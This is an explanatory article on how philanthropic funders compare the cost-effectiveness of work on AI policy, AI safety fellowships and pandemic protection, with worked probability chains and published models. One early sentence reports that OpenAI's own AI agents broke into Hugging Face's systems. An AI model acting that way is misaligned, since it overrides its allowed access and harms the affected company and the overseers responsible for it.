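# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of different strategies for reducing catastrophic risk

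## What funders are comparing and why it is hard

Some philanthropic funders pay for work that might lower the chance of a global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by advanced AI. They have to choose among very different kinds of work, and many try to do so by comparing cost-effectiveness, the expected benefit per dollar spent.

Suppose a funder has $5 million to give. The money could support an AI policy group for several years, buy protective equipment for a pandemic that may never come, or pay for a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. There is a plausible case for each option, but they are hard to compare because one produces draft laws, another a stockpile of equipment and the third trained researchers, and no market or trial shows how much one of these is worth relative to another.

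### The strategies and the funders

Technical AI safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to catch them when they do not. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does this work, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

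AI policy work, also called AI governance, tries to shape laws, company practices and international agreements, and to develop technical ways of checking compliance. Capacity building means recruiting and training people, for example through fellowships for safety researchers such as MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg analysed the project lists of these four fellowships in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Biosecurity work tries to prevent the deliberate misuse of biotechnology and to have protective equipment and detection ready in case prevention fails. Some funders also support work on nuclear weapons policy.

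Coefficient Giving is far larger than the other funders here. Its global catastrophic risks division expects to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, according to its recruitment notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. That is close to the total for the whole organisation in 2025, when it directed a little over $1 billion to causes that also included global health and farm animal welfare (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). The AI policy team alone moved more than $140 million that year. Each grantmaker in the risk division is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, so $5 million decisions are routine.

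Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them, directed over $50 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for the 2025 round, and the fund estimates between $20 million and $40 million for 2026.

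The Long-Term Future Fund was much smaller but reached projects that the others rarely saw. According to EA Funds, which houses it, the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. That is about $4 million a year, with an average grant of a little over $40,000. In 2026 its managers decided to close it. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* allocates about $2.8 million of the last $3.7 million or so to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to starting a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Much of the larger share will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders use the same evaluators and split the cost of grants they all want to make. Its first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

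Small donors who don't want to choose for themselves currently have little outside guidance. Giving What We Can assesses charity evaluators on donors' behalf, but the two funds it had relied on in this field, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, are both closing. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the group explains that it approached eight possible replacements for assessment in 2026 and found one available and ready, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy.

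The sums may soon be much larger. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. Stan described this projection as conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. But Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that several of the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI and would have far less to give after a crash.

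### The basic terms

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that severely harms humanity on a global scale. The example in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* is a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Existential risk is narrower. It covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives an example of such a loss, a global totalitarian government that nobody can ever remove. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

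Funders who quantify existential risk often use basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point of absolute probability. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10%, and a programme reduces it by 0.1% in relative terms. The absolute risk falls from 10% to 9.99%, which is one basis point. If the chance were 1%, the same relative reduction would be a tenth of a basis point. Funders therefore need an estimate of how large the risk is to convert a relative reduction into an absolute one.

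The marginal grant is the one that an additional dollar would pay for, and it is usually weaker than the average grant. Early in 2026, for example, GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches and recommends global health programmes, lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it derives from the value of giving cash to very poor people. It estimated in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that the change might add around $90 million of grants that year. Most of what GiveWell funds is well above the threshold, but a donor deciding whether to give it one more dollar should look at the grants near the threshold.

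Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the fellowship anyway, the $5 million paid only for whatever that funder did with the money it saved. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, applied this reasoning to Open Philanthropy's giving. Because GiveWell's other donors could already cover many of its best opportunities, Berger and Oehlsen judged Open Philanthropy's contribution by the weaker opportunities that remained.

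A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project's spending is supposed to reduce risk. For the fellowship, the steps might be that the money pays stipends, some fellows become researchers, some of those researchers find useful safety methods, AI companies adopt a few of the methods, and one of the methods averts a disaster. Longview asked for a theory of change that the public could read before it made a grant from its Emerging Challenges Fund. Only the early steps are easy to count. The number of researchers trained is a proxy, a measurable intermediate result used in place of the risk reduced, and it is a good proxy only to the extent that the later steps follow.

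### How the comparison works in global health

A funder's bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. Open Philanthropy had an explicit bar for global health, and how it set that bar shows what a funder needs before it can use a single number as a bar.

Open Philanthropy defined one unit of value as the benefit of giving $1 to a person who earns $50,000 a year. It assumed that a 1% rise in income does the same good at any level of income, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units. It measured health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, each of which is one year of healthy life lost. Studies of how people trade money against health mostly find that they would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra healthy year. At an income of $50,000 that is $25,000 to $500,000, and Open Philanthropy settled on $100,000,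 as set out in Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*.

In July 2022 the bar was roughly 1,100 to 1,200 times the money spent, so a grant had to avert a DALY for about $83 to $91 ($100,000 divided by the bar). By October 2023 Berger and Oehlsen had raised the bar to slightly over 2,000 times, or about $50 per DALY. A grant could also meet this higher bar by raising the incomes of four people by 1% for a year for each dollar spent.

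A funder's bar depends on what else its money could do, so it can change even if bed nets work as well as before. Open Philanthropy's bar rose because its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, it had found more to fund in catastrophic risk, and its newer health programmes had turned up strong opportunities that pushed out weaker ones. In July 2026 the funder lowered the bar to about 1,000 times, or $100 per DALY, chiefly because it expected much more money to arrive in later years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

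A funder that measures all its programmes in the same unit and holds them to the same cost-effectiveness bar can shift money between them until the last dollar does equal good in each. *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024), published by Open Philanthropy, summarises a paper in which Emily Oehlsen, then the managing director of Open Philanthropy's health portfolio, set out this principle of equal marginal returns.

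The method works in health because its inputs come from observation. Governments and researchers count deaths and run trials. In one large randomised trial, mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin cut child mortality by about 14%. Even speculative health projects target harms that can be measured. Coefficient Giving once considered a $350,000 grant for a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to validate the scanner, use it, and then get lead out of the market. Multiplying its best guesses for these steps, the funder expected the scanner to remove 0.16% of the world's lead burden. Because the harm from lead had been estimated from observation, the funder could convert that share into about 23,000 healthy years, at roughly $15 per DALY.

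Funders' estimates tend to agree less when they rest on more guesses, even if they use the same unit. In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, which mostly fund direct services with strong evidence, Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, which include many bets on policy and research, its estimates were about 3 times GiveWell's, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). GiveWell considered estimates for speculative work "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions". Nearly all grants to reduce catastrophic risk are speculative in this sense.

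### Why the method does not carry over

Open Philanthropy asked how much health a health grant would add, and how much a risk grant would reduce the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. Nobody can check the second answer afterwards. Across ten thousand copies of the world, each facing a 10% risk, a grant that cut the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would lower the expected number of catastrophes from 1,000 to 999. But funders see only one world, where the grant may have helped or been useless if no catastrophe comes, and may still have been a good bet if one does. Some of the steps between a grant and a lower risk can be tested. For example, a laboratory can measure how well a mask filters air, but it can't measure how much that filtration reduces the risk of catastrophe.

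The proxies also differ in kind and in timing. A policy group may win or lose its main fight within a year or two. A new researcher may take longer than that to produce anything useful, but may then keep doing so for decades. Protective equipment does almost nothing until a pandemic begins, and it ages in storage. In health, studies of what people will pay provided an exchange rate between income and years of life, but there is no comparable study of how many trained researchers are worth one good law.

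Cost-effectiveness estimates depend heavily on worldview assumptions, which are contested beliefs such as how likely an AI catastrophe is, how soon it may come, and how much future people count. In an invented example, two funders agree that $5 million would remove one ten-thousandth of the existential risk from AI if spent on AI policy, or one thousandth of the existential risk from pandemics if spent on protective equipment. The first funder puts the AI risk at 20% and the pandemic risk at 0.1%, so policy would reduce existential risk by 0.2 basis points and equipment by 0.01, making policy 20 times as cost-effective. The second puts the risks at 2% and 1%, so policy would reduce existential risk by 0.02 basis points and equipment by 0.1, making equipment five times as cost-effective.

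Beliefs about timing matter about as much. A fellowship is worth much less if the decisive years for AI come before its graduates can contribute, and Coefficient Giving keeps a separate team for projects that matter most if AI develops quickly. People who want the same outcome can also disagree about one step in how a grant would lead to it. When Longview described its funds to prospective donors, one reader valued broad field-building on AI sentience at approximately zero, arguing that the recruits would settle into the wrong questions and nobody could redirect them later. The manager of Longview's fund for that subject, who also wanted a good long-term future, had been directing about half of its money to field-building.

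The value of one strategy can also depend on how much funders have already spent on another. A health funder can add up its grants one by one, because vaccinating a child in the Congo does not change the value of fortifying flour in India. Trained safety researchers, however, need organisations to hire them. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of programmes for finding and developing people and far fewer for starting organisations. If that is right, each new fellowship place is worth less than the last until someone founds organisations to hire the graduates, and a grant to such an organisation makes every fellowship more valuable.

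Open Philanthropy set up a team to compare grants of this kind. It and other funders have two sources of evidence. They can examine what past grants achieved that would not have happened anyway, and they can write out a project's theory of change and put a probability on each step. The funder with $5 million still has to decide which of the policy group, the equipment and the fellowship is cost-effective enough to fund, and that threshold depends on how much money the funder has and how fast it means to spend it.

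## Estimating a grant's effect from its theory of change

To estimate a grant's effect from its theory of change, a funder estimates how likely the project is to complete every step and how much risk it would remove if it did. Most projects in this field have the same four steps: the grantees do the work, the work is good, people in a position to act on it use it, and that use lowers the risk. For example, a researcher who finds a sound safety method that no AI company adopts has completed only the first two.

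The estimate multiplies five quantities:

**Risk reduced = baseline risk of the hazard × share of that risk the strategy addresses × probability that all steps succeed × fraction of the addressed risk removed on success × counterfactual share**

The baseline risk is the chance that, without the grant, the hazard causes an existential catastrophe within a fixed period. The strategy usually addresses only a share of this risk. For example, a US law on AI companies does little about developers elsewhere. Even complete success would remove only a fraction of that share. The counterfactual share is the part of the success that would not have happened without the grant. Dividing the grant's cost by the reduction in risk, measured in basis points, gives the cost per basis point of risk reduction.

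### Two invented grants

Suppose the funder with $5 million is choosing between the AI policy group and the pandemic equipment. Every number in this example is invented.

| | AI policy group | Pandemic equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline existential risk | 5% | 1% |
| Share of the risk addressed | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Probability that all steps succeed | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Fraction of addressed risk removed on success | 0.1 | 0.1 |
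| Counterfactual share | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Risk reduced | 0.06 basis points | 0.15 basis points |
| Cost per basis point | about $83 million | about $33 million |

The policy group wants a law that makes AI companies submit their most powerful models to outside safety tests. The funder estimates an 80% chance that the group hires the right people and finishes a draft, and a 50% chance that the draft would work if enacted. It estimates a 10% chance that the legislature passes the draft in recognisable form, and a 50% chance that a regulator enforces it properly. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance that every step succeeds. Several other groups want a similar law, so the funder credits its own grant with 30% of the effect.

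The funder estimates an 80% chance that the supplier will deliver the equipment, a 50% chance that the equipment will keep out the pathogen that actually arrives, a 50% chance that it will reach essential workers in time, and a 50% chance that they will wear it properly. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that all four will happen.

On these numbers the equipment is two and a half times as cost-effective. But if the funder thinks the existential risk from AI is 20%, the policy grant removes 0.24 basis points at about $21 million each, and the order reverses. (How funders treat inputs as disputed as this one is a subject for a later section.)

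Because the quantities are multiplied together, a fourfold error in any of them causes a fourfold error in the answer. It therefore makes sense to spend the most time on the inputs whose plausible range is widest in proportional terms. The policy group's chance of finishing a draft might be 60% or 95%, which changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. Its chance of getting the draft through the legislature might be 1% or 20%, which changes it by a factor of 20.

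### How a grantmaker vets the steps

A grantmaker can start with a base rate, which is how often comparable projects succeeded at the same step. For the policy group, that might be the share of technology bills with similar backing that the same legislature passed in the last ten years. The hard part is deciding which projects are comparable.

Buhl (2023), in *Speedrun*, faced this choice when estimating the cost of developing a cheaper and more comfortable protective suit for pandemics. The investigation took about 15 hours and was meant to help the research group Rethink Priorities decide whether to start such a project. Salaries and prototypes added up to $4.7 million to $15.2 million, which seemed low. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had signed a $19.3 million contract for lighter protective equipment, a fairly close match. NASA had spent $420 million on new spacesuits, but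 Buhl set that case aside because spacesuits need more new technology. Buhl settled on a range of $10 million to $50 million and called the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

Precedents can also expose a weak step in a theory of change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that the US national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022. That would last just over ten days if about 50 million essential workers each used one a day. Many states had also begun to discard the equipment they bought in 2020, because it was expiring and storing it had come to seem a waste of money. A funder whose equipment would be stored in a state warehouse should therefore be cautious about assuming it will still be there when a pandemic begins.

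Interviews help most with steps that someone has observed. A former congressional aide can explain what usually stops a bill from passing, but no one has observed what fraction of an existential risk a law removes. For its report on biological risks, Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, interviewed policymakers and published reviews by two outside experts. It then recommended two organisations, SecureBio and IBBIS, according to its *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*.

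However, experts in a small field are often not independent of one another. One of the two reviewers was Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy, who also wrote, with Ethan Alley, the source of Buhl's figure for how much protective equipment would reduce the risk. A funder who consulted both the report and the estimate might mistake them for two fully independent opinions.

The counterfactual share is one of the few inputs that a funder can test directly. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes how Open Philanthropy sometimes tested its belief that a project would otherwise go unfunded, either by approaching other funders or by paying only part of what the applicant asked for.

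Before paying, a grantmaker should also ask what would show early that a step has failed. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defending against engineered pathogens, handles this unusually well by setting a "victory condition" for each of the three pillars it covers in detail. For protective equipment, the condition is that most of the world's critical workers can get, within 24 hours, a reusable respirator that filters out at least 99% of particles. *The Four Pillars* estimates that the United States could meet this condition by the end of 2027 by stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million. For detection, the condition is that the authorities recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, so the system has to detect the pathogen when about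 0.1% of people have had it. A funder can check both conditions without waiting for a pandemic.

The policy group could set similar markers, such as a sponsor for its bill within a year and a committee hearing within two. If the group missed one, the funder could lower its estimate before renewing the grant, though the law might still pass.

### When a grant could do harm

Some grants make matters worse. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), one grantmaker assesses each application and scores it from -5 to +5. Other managers may then add scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists its main worries as work that speeds up AI development and work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

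A funder can account for harm by subtracting it in the chain formula. Suppose the policy group, which has a 2% chance of success, also has a 1% chance of provoking a backlash that raises the risk by as much as success would lower it. The expected benefit halves to 0.03 basis points, and the price doubles to about $167 million. When success is unlikely, even a small chance of harm can cancel most of the value, so it deserves as much attention as the steps that lead to success.

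The equipment grant looks safer in this respect. Buhl considered whether better suits might make attackers more willing to use a biological weapon, since the suits could protect their own side. But the suits would also protect the defenders, and Buhl judged the overall increase in risk to be small at most.

Few funders vet every step of every grant to this standard. Toner describes a rule at Open Philanthropy that required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least half of the money each programme officer gave away. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. The last 10% only had to pass some basic checks. Open Philanthropy therefore relied for much of its giving on the judgment of the officer who knew the field. The ARM Fund prefers a clear theory of change but will sometimes fund a project with a vague one.

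### Estimates for a protective suit

Published estimates for extinction-level biological risks go back at least to 2017, when *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) compared the cost-effectiveness of reducing such risks with that of existing biosecurity work. Buhl's estimate is useful here because it is for one project and includes its inputs.

In Buhl's theory of change, engineers develop the suit, and either governments stockpile enough for perhaps a tenth of the population or manufacturers prepare to make it quickly. In a deadly pandemic, medical staff and other essential workers wear the suits, so people still have food and electricity. That prevents the panic and conflict that might otherwise cause civilisation to collapse.

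Buhl estimated the existential risk from pandemics this century at 0.0002% to 3%, and assumed that the suit would cut it by 0.5% to 5% in relative terms. With a cost of $10 million to $50 million, the model gave a median of $27 million per basis point, with a 70% confidence interval of $1.8 million to $260 million.

The baseline risk contributes by far the most uncertainty, because its highest value is 15,000 times its lowest, compared with ten times for the relative reduction and five times for the cost. More work on the engineering budget would have barely narrowed the range of results.

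The hardest step may be getting governments to stockpile the suit or manufacturers ready to produce it. Buhl also took this step for granted and left its cost out of the model. Aman Patel, who worked on a scheme to guarantee a market for protective equipment, was 80% to 90% confident that low demand was the biggest obstacle. Patel thought companies would develop better equipment themselves if anyone wanted to buy it. If the chance of adoption were 10% instead of 100%, the $27 million would become $270 million, before adding the cost of the stockpile.

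*The Four Pillars* avoids part of this problem by relying on respirators that companies already sell. RAND, a research organisation, also recommends stockpiling enough of them for the vital workforce. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reported that Snyder-Beattie's team thought its four-pillar plan could cut the risk of extinction from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. *The Four Pillars* suggests that widespread protection under the first three pillars might cost less than $1 billion. If spending $1 billion on those three halved a 1% risk, it would remove 50 basis points at a cost of $20 million each. That figure assumes success is certain, so most of the vetting would have to go into estimating how much lower the real chance is.

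### An estimate for AI policy, and how it turned out

In October 2025 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, announced that he was running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill that requires developers of large AI models to report safety incidents and follow a safety plan. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman (2025) estimated how a donation to the campaign would affect existential risk.

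Neyman thought there was a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and that each extra vote would cost $300. At that price, $85,000 would buy about 283 votes, enough to reverse 28% of those narrow defeats and raise the chance of winning by 0.45 percentage points. Neyman multiplied this by 2.5 for money given on the day of the announcement, because strong early fundraising attracts endorsements. Neyman then took off 10% in case it also provoked opponents to spend more, which left an increase of about one percentage point.

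The second part is the value of a win. Neyman believed that existential risk would differ by about 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government made generally wise or unwise decisions about AI. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of what the government does, weighted by importance, and Bores might make Congress 2% better on AI. Neyman then doubled the product because Bores might have as much influence in other ways, such as in the cabinet. The result is 5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or two basis points. Raising the chance of a win by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.02 basis points, so the donation costs about $4.3 million per basis point.

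The first part had some data behind it, and Neyman considered it much more precise than the second. The second part consists of four judgments that no election result can confirm, but it affects the answer just as much. If Bores would have made Congress only 0.2% better, the price would be $43 million.

Six months later, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman raised the estimated chance of winning from 20% to 30% but considered additional donations less valuable. Both sides had spent more than Neyman expected, so $3,500 would now bring in about five votes instead of twelve, and the benefit of early fundraising was gone. Neyman now estimated that $3,500 would raise the chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. If a win is still worth two basis points, that is about $17 million per basis point, four times the October estimate. Neyman had also come to think that a win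 would be worth more, but gave no new number.

Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that groups favouring AI regulation, one of them backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and that a group tied to OpenAI's president had spent $8 million opposing him. The defeat is weak evidence about whether the estimate was sound, since a candidate with a 30% chance loses seven times in ten.

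Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores. The value of electing Bores depends on who would have held the seat otherwise. If that person would do half as much for AI safety, the estimate falls from two basis points to one. Neyman's case rested partly on Bores's expertise and on his making AI safety a first priority. Lasher's pledge doesn't replace either of these, so some difference between the two probably remained.

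The campaign also carried a risk that the October calculation left out. According to Neyman, the group opposing Bores wanted to make an example of him so that other legislators would be afraid to support AI safety. If that strategy works, an expensive and well-publicised defeat may leave the cause worse off than if Bores had never run.

### What multiplying probabilities gets wrong

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50%, which implied an overall chance of under 2%. Yudkowsky discussed the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination.

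Yudkowsky's main explanation was that each probability in a chain has to be conditional on the success of all the earlier steps. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than the forecaster first imagined. In the passage Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the later contests with his original view of Trump, without updating it for the wins that must have come before.

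The same mistake can make a policy grant look much worse than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill has to get through a committee, a vote and a regulator. There is a 20% chance that the public becomes alarmed about AI, in which case the bill has an 80% chance of passing each step. Otherwise it has a 5% chance at each. The average chance per step is 20%, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.8%. But if the public is alarmed, the bill has a 51% chance of passing all three steps. Its overall chance is therefore about 10%, nearly thirteen times the 0.8% estimate.

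The estimate will also be too low if it leaves out other ways the grant could have an effect. If the legislature rejects the policy group's bill, AI companies might still adopt the tests voluntarily, or another country might copy the draft. Neyman made this kind of correction by doubling an estimate to account for influence outside Congress.

But the correction can go too far. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can make almost any event look likely by listing many ways it could happen, slightly overestimating the chance of each, and adding them up. If the policy group names ten routes to success at 2% each, the total is 20%. Halving each estimate lowers the total to 10%. If all ten routes depend on the same public alarm, they will mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one works is lower still.

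Leaving a step out of the chain makes the estimate too high, the opposite of the error in Silver's chain. People tend to overestimate the chance of success even when they list the steps. Farnam Street's *Mental Model* quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who observed in 1974 that a system with many essential parts can be likely to fail even if each part is reliable. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have a 35% chance of all succeeding. A planner who forgot four of them would estimate 53%.

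The length of a chain doesn't by itself make an estimate cautious or optimistic. A grantmaker can check the estimate by converting the final probability into a count of projects. If the policy group has a 2% chance of success, about one in fifty such groups should end with a well-enforced law. A grantmaker who knows the history of the field may find that rate far too low or far too high, and can then look for the step that caused the error.

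### Starting from the whole field

Alternatively, the evaluator can work from the top down, estimating how much risk an entire field removes and dividing by the field's size, rather than following one project through its steps. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* is an early example, in which readers estimate the total existential risk from AI and then how large the safety community will be by the time dangerous systems exist.

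The method is common for technical AI safety, where the steps in a chain for one researcher are hard to estimate. The researcher has to be working on an approach that turns out to be right, and that approach has to avert a catastrophe that nothing else would have averted. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) preferred to work from the top down because one person's effect is too small to have intuitions about, unlike the whole community's.

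In work done some years before its publication, NunoSempere assumed that the community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% in absolute terms. The other inputs were 300 to 10,000 people, a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and an average career so far of three to seven years. For example, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $1 billion. If together they reduced risk by 30 basis points, each basis point would cost about $33 million. With the full ranges, the model gave a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

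That matches Buhl's median for the protective suit, but the ranges are so wide that the match isn't evidence that the two are equally cost-effective.

A top-down estimate avoids the long chain of probabilities, but most of its uncertainty is in one number, the effect of the whole field. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how much the result can depend on that number. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by 5 percentage points, an expected reduction of 0.1 basis points each. In its pessimistic case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of cutting it by 1 percentage point, which is a thousandth as much per researcher.

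In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a student choosing a career, assumed that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5% in relative terms. Hazem acknowledged that nobody had measured this effect, and that its assumed size largely determines whether a field of about 1,100 people is estimated to lower the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points. Hazem also used a baseline risk of 0.75%, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, until one of its members pointed out that the group's figure was 25%. Correcting the baseline would make the estimated benefit about thirty times larger.

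Dividing by the size of the field also gives the average effect of a researcher, while a funder needs the effect of adding one more. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* argues that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have of averting a disaster. Hazem's assumption about doublings takes this into account. Suppose each doubling removes the same amount of risk. If a field grows from one person to 1,024, it doubles ten times, and the last doubling takes 512 new people to remove as much risk as one new person did in the first. The next person to join then removes only about a seventh as much risk as the average researcher.

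The total might be negative, in which case dividing it by the number of researchers would give an average harm per researcher. NunoSempere modelled only the benefits of the safety community, but noted that it may have drawn the attention of less scrupulous people to how powerful AI could become. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's estimate, thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell.

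Top-down estimates for pandemics can use better data, but the data may be about a different risk. *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness* uses epidemic deaths from 1500 to 2023 to project about 1.6 million deaths a year, and concludes that preparedness averts 0.00236 DALYs per dollar, or one DALY for about $424. That is more than four times the cost per DALY at Coefficient Giving's current bar for global health. But the historical data come mostly from natural epidemics, and past epidemics that humanity survived can't show how likely an engineered pathogen is to cause extinction.

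The funder with $5 million cannot use a top-down estimate to choose between this policy group and another, because it treats every dollar in the field alike. That comparison requires a chain of steps built for the specific project. But the funder can use a top-down estimate to check the chain for large errors. At the invented cost of $83 million per basis point, the roughly $140 million that Coefficient Giving's AI policy team directed in 2025 would remove 1.7 of the 500 basis points in a 5% risk. If a policy group's chain implied a cost of $500,000 per basis point, the same money would remove 280 basis points, so one year's grants would eliminate more than half of all existential risk from AI. Either the group is more than 100 times as cost-effective as its peers or, more plausibly, its chain left something out.

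## Published models that compare strategies

Several groups have published models that compare whole strategies, with inputs that other people can inspect and often change. Some models express the effects of every strategy in years of life or reductions in long-term risk. Others use a narrower unit, such as a year of research, and compare only programmes that produce it.

### Years of life as the common unit

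In late 2023, Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, an online tool that compared work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in DALYs averted per $1,000 spent. Users entered a range for each uncertain input, such as a project's cost or its effect on the risk. The tool then drew 150,000 sets of random values from these ranges and calculated a result for each set, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

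The chain formula in the previous section averages over success and failure, but Rethink Priorities simulated them separately. Each run randomly determined whether the project had any effect and, if so, whether it was good or bad. In the default settings, a very large AI alignment programme, costing $8 billion to $20 billion, had a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it had an effect, there was a 70% chance that it reduced the risk and a 30% chance that it raised it. The increase would be 30% as large as the reduction, so the possible harm cancelled about an eighth of the expected benefit (30% × 30% = 9%, compared with 70%).

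A project scored zero in any run where no catastrophe was coming, or where the project failed to prevent one. If it prevented extinction, its score counted all the human life that followed, by default until the year 3023 and with a population limited by what the Earth can support. Vasco Grilo, a user of the tool, listed the default results, some of which are below. The figures for existential risk changed from run to run, so only their rough size matters.

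| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Small project against AI misuse | 269,000 |
| Small nuclear safety project | 48,000 |
| Small project against biological risks | 8,915 |
| Small project against AI misalignment | 1,718 |
| Very large AI alignment programme | 1,611 |
| Small project against natural disasters | 1,558 |
| Campaign for cage-free hens | 714 |
| GiveWell's bar | 21 |
| Cash transfers | 2 |

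The figure for GiveWell's bar is about $48 per DALY, close to the bar that Open Philanthropy used for global health at the time. The figures for existential risk have no comparable benchmark. Taken literally, they imply that a small project against AI misuse would be about 157 times as cost-effective as one against misalignment, which in turn would be barely better than preparing for natural disasters. Derek Shiller, who wrote Rethink Priorities' description of the model, advised Grilo to put very little trust in the defaults. The team had meant to supply values reflecting the best evidence and expert opinion, but had trouble agreeing on them.

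NunoSempere thought the defaults for AI were too pessimistic, and calculated that the very large programme would lower existential risk by about 0.6 percentage points (60 basis points) over a century, before subtracting the possible harm. The programme would cost $8 billion to $20 billion, or $133 million to $333 million per basis point. In the later review of funding thresholds, NunoSempere gives the cost per basis point as $1.6 million to $4 million, which is an arithmetical error.

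The model's output supports the higher price. Ten billion people living for 1,000 years each live ten trillion years in total, so one basis point is worth a billion years of life. At $133 million to $333 million per basis point, $1,000 buys roughly 3,000 to 7,500 years of life, which is within a factor of five of the 1,611 DALYs in the table. At the lower price of $1.6 million to $4 million, $1,000 would buy at least 250,000 years.

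Shiller defended the low chance of success by arguing that if alignment is very hard, it may be impossible to solve with any amount of money, and if it is easy, somebody will probably solve it without the programme. If its difficulty is in between, the programme would still have to persuade AI companies and governments to adopt the solution.

Users could also remove the thousand-year limit and let humanity spread to other stars. The results then depended mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they expand. Expanding twice as fast fills eight times the volume of space, so a small chance of fast expansion can account for most of the expected value.

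With such a long future, 150,000 runs were too few to show even whether the average was positive. Dan Keys, a commenter, suggested that this was because a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction makes a difference in only one or two of those runs. If the project backfires in one of them, and humanity would otherwise have had an enormous future, the whole average turns negative. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilized only after billions of runs. Keys proposed calculating the chance of an effect directly and simulating only the value of the future.

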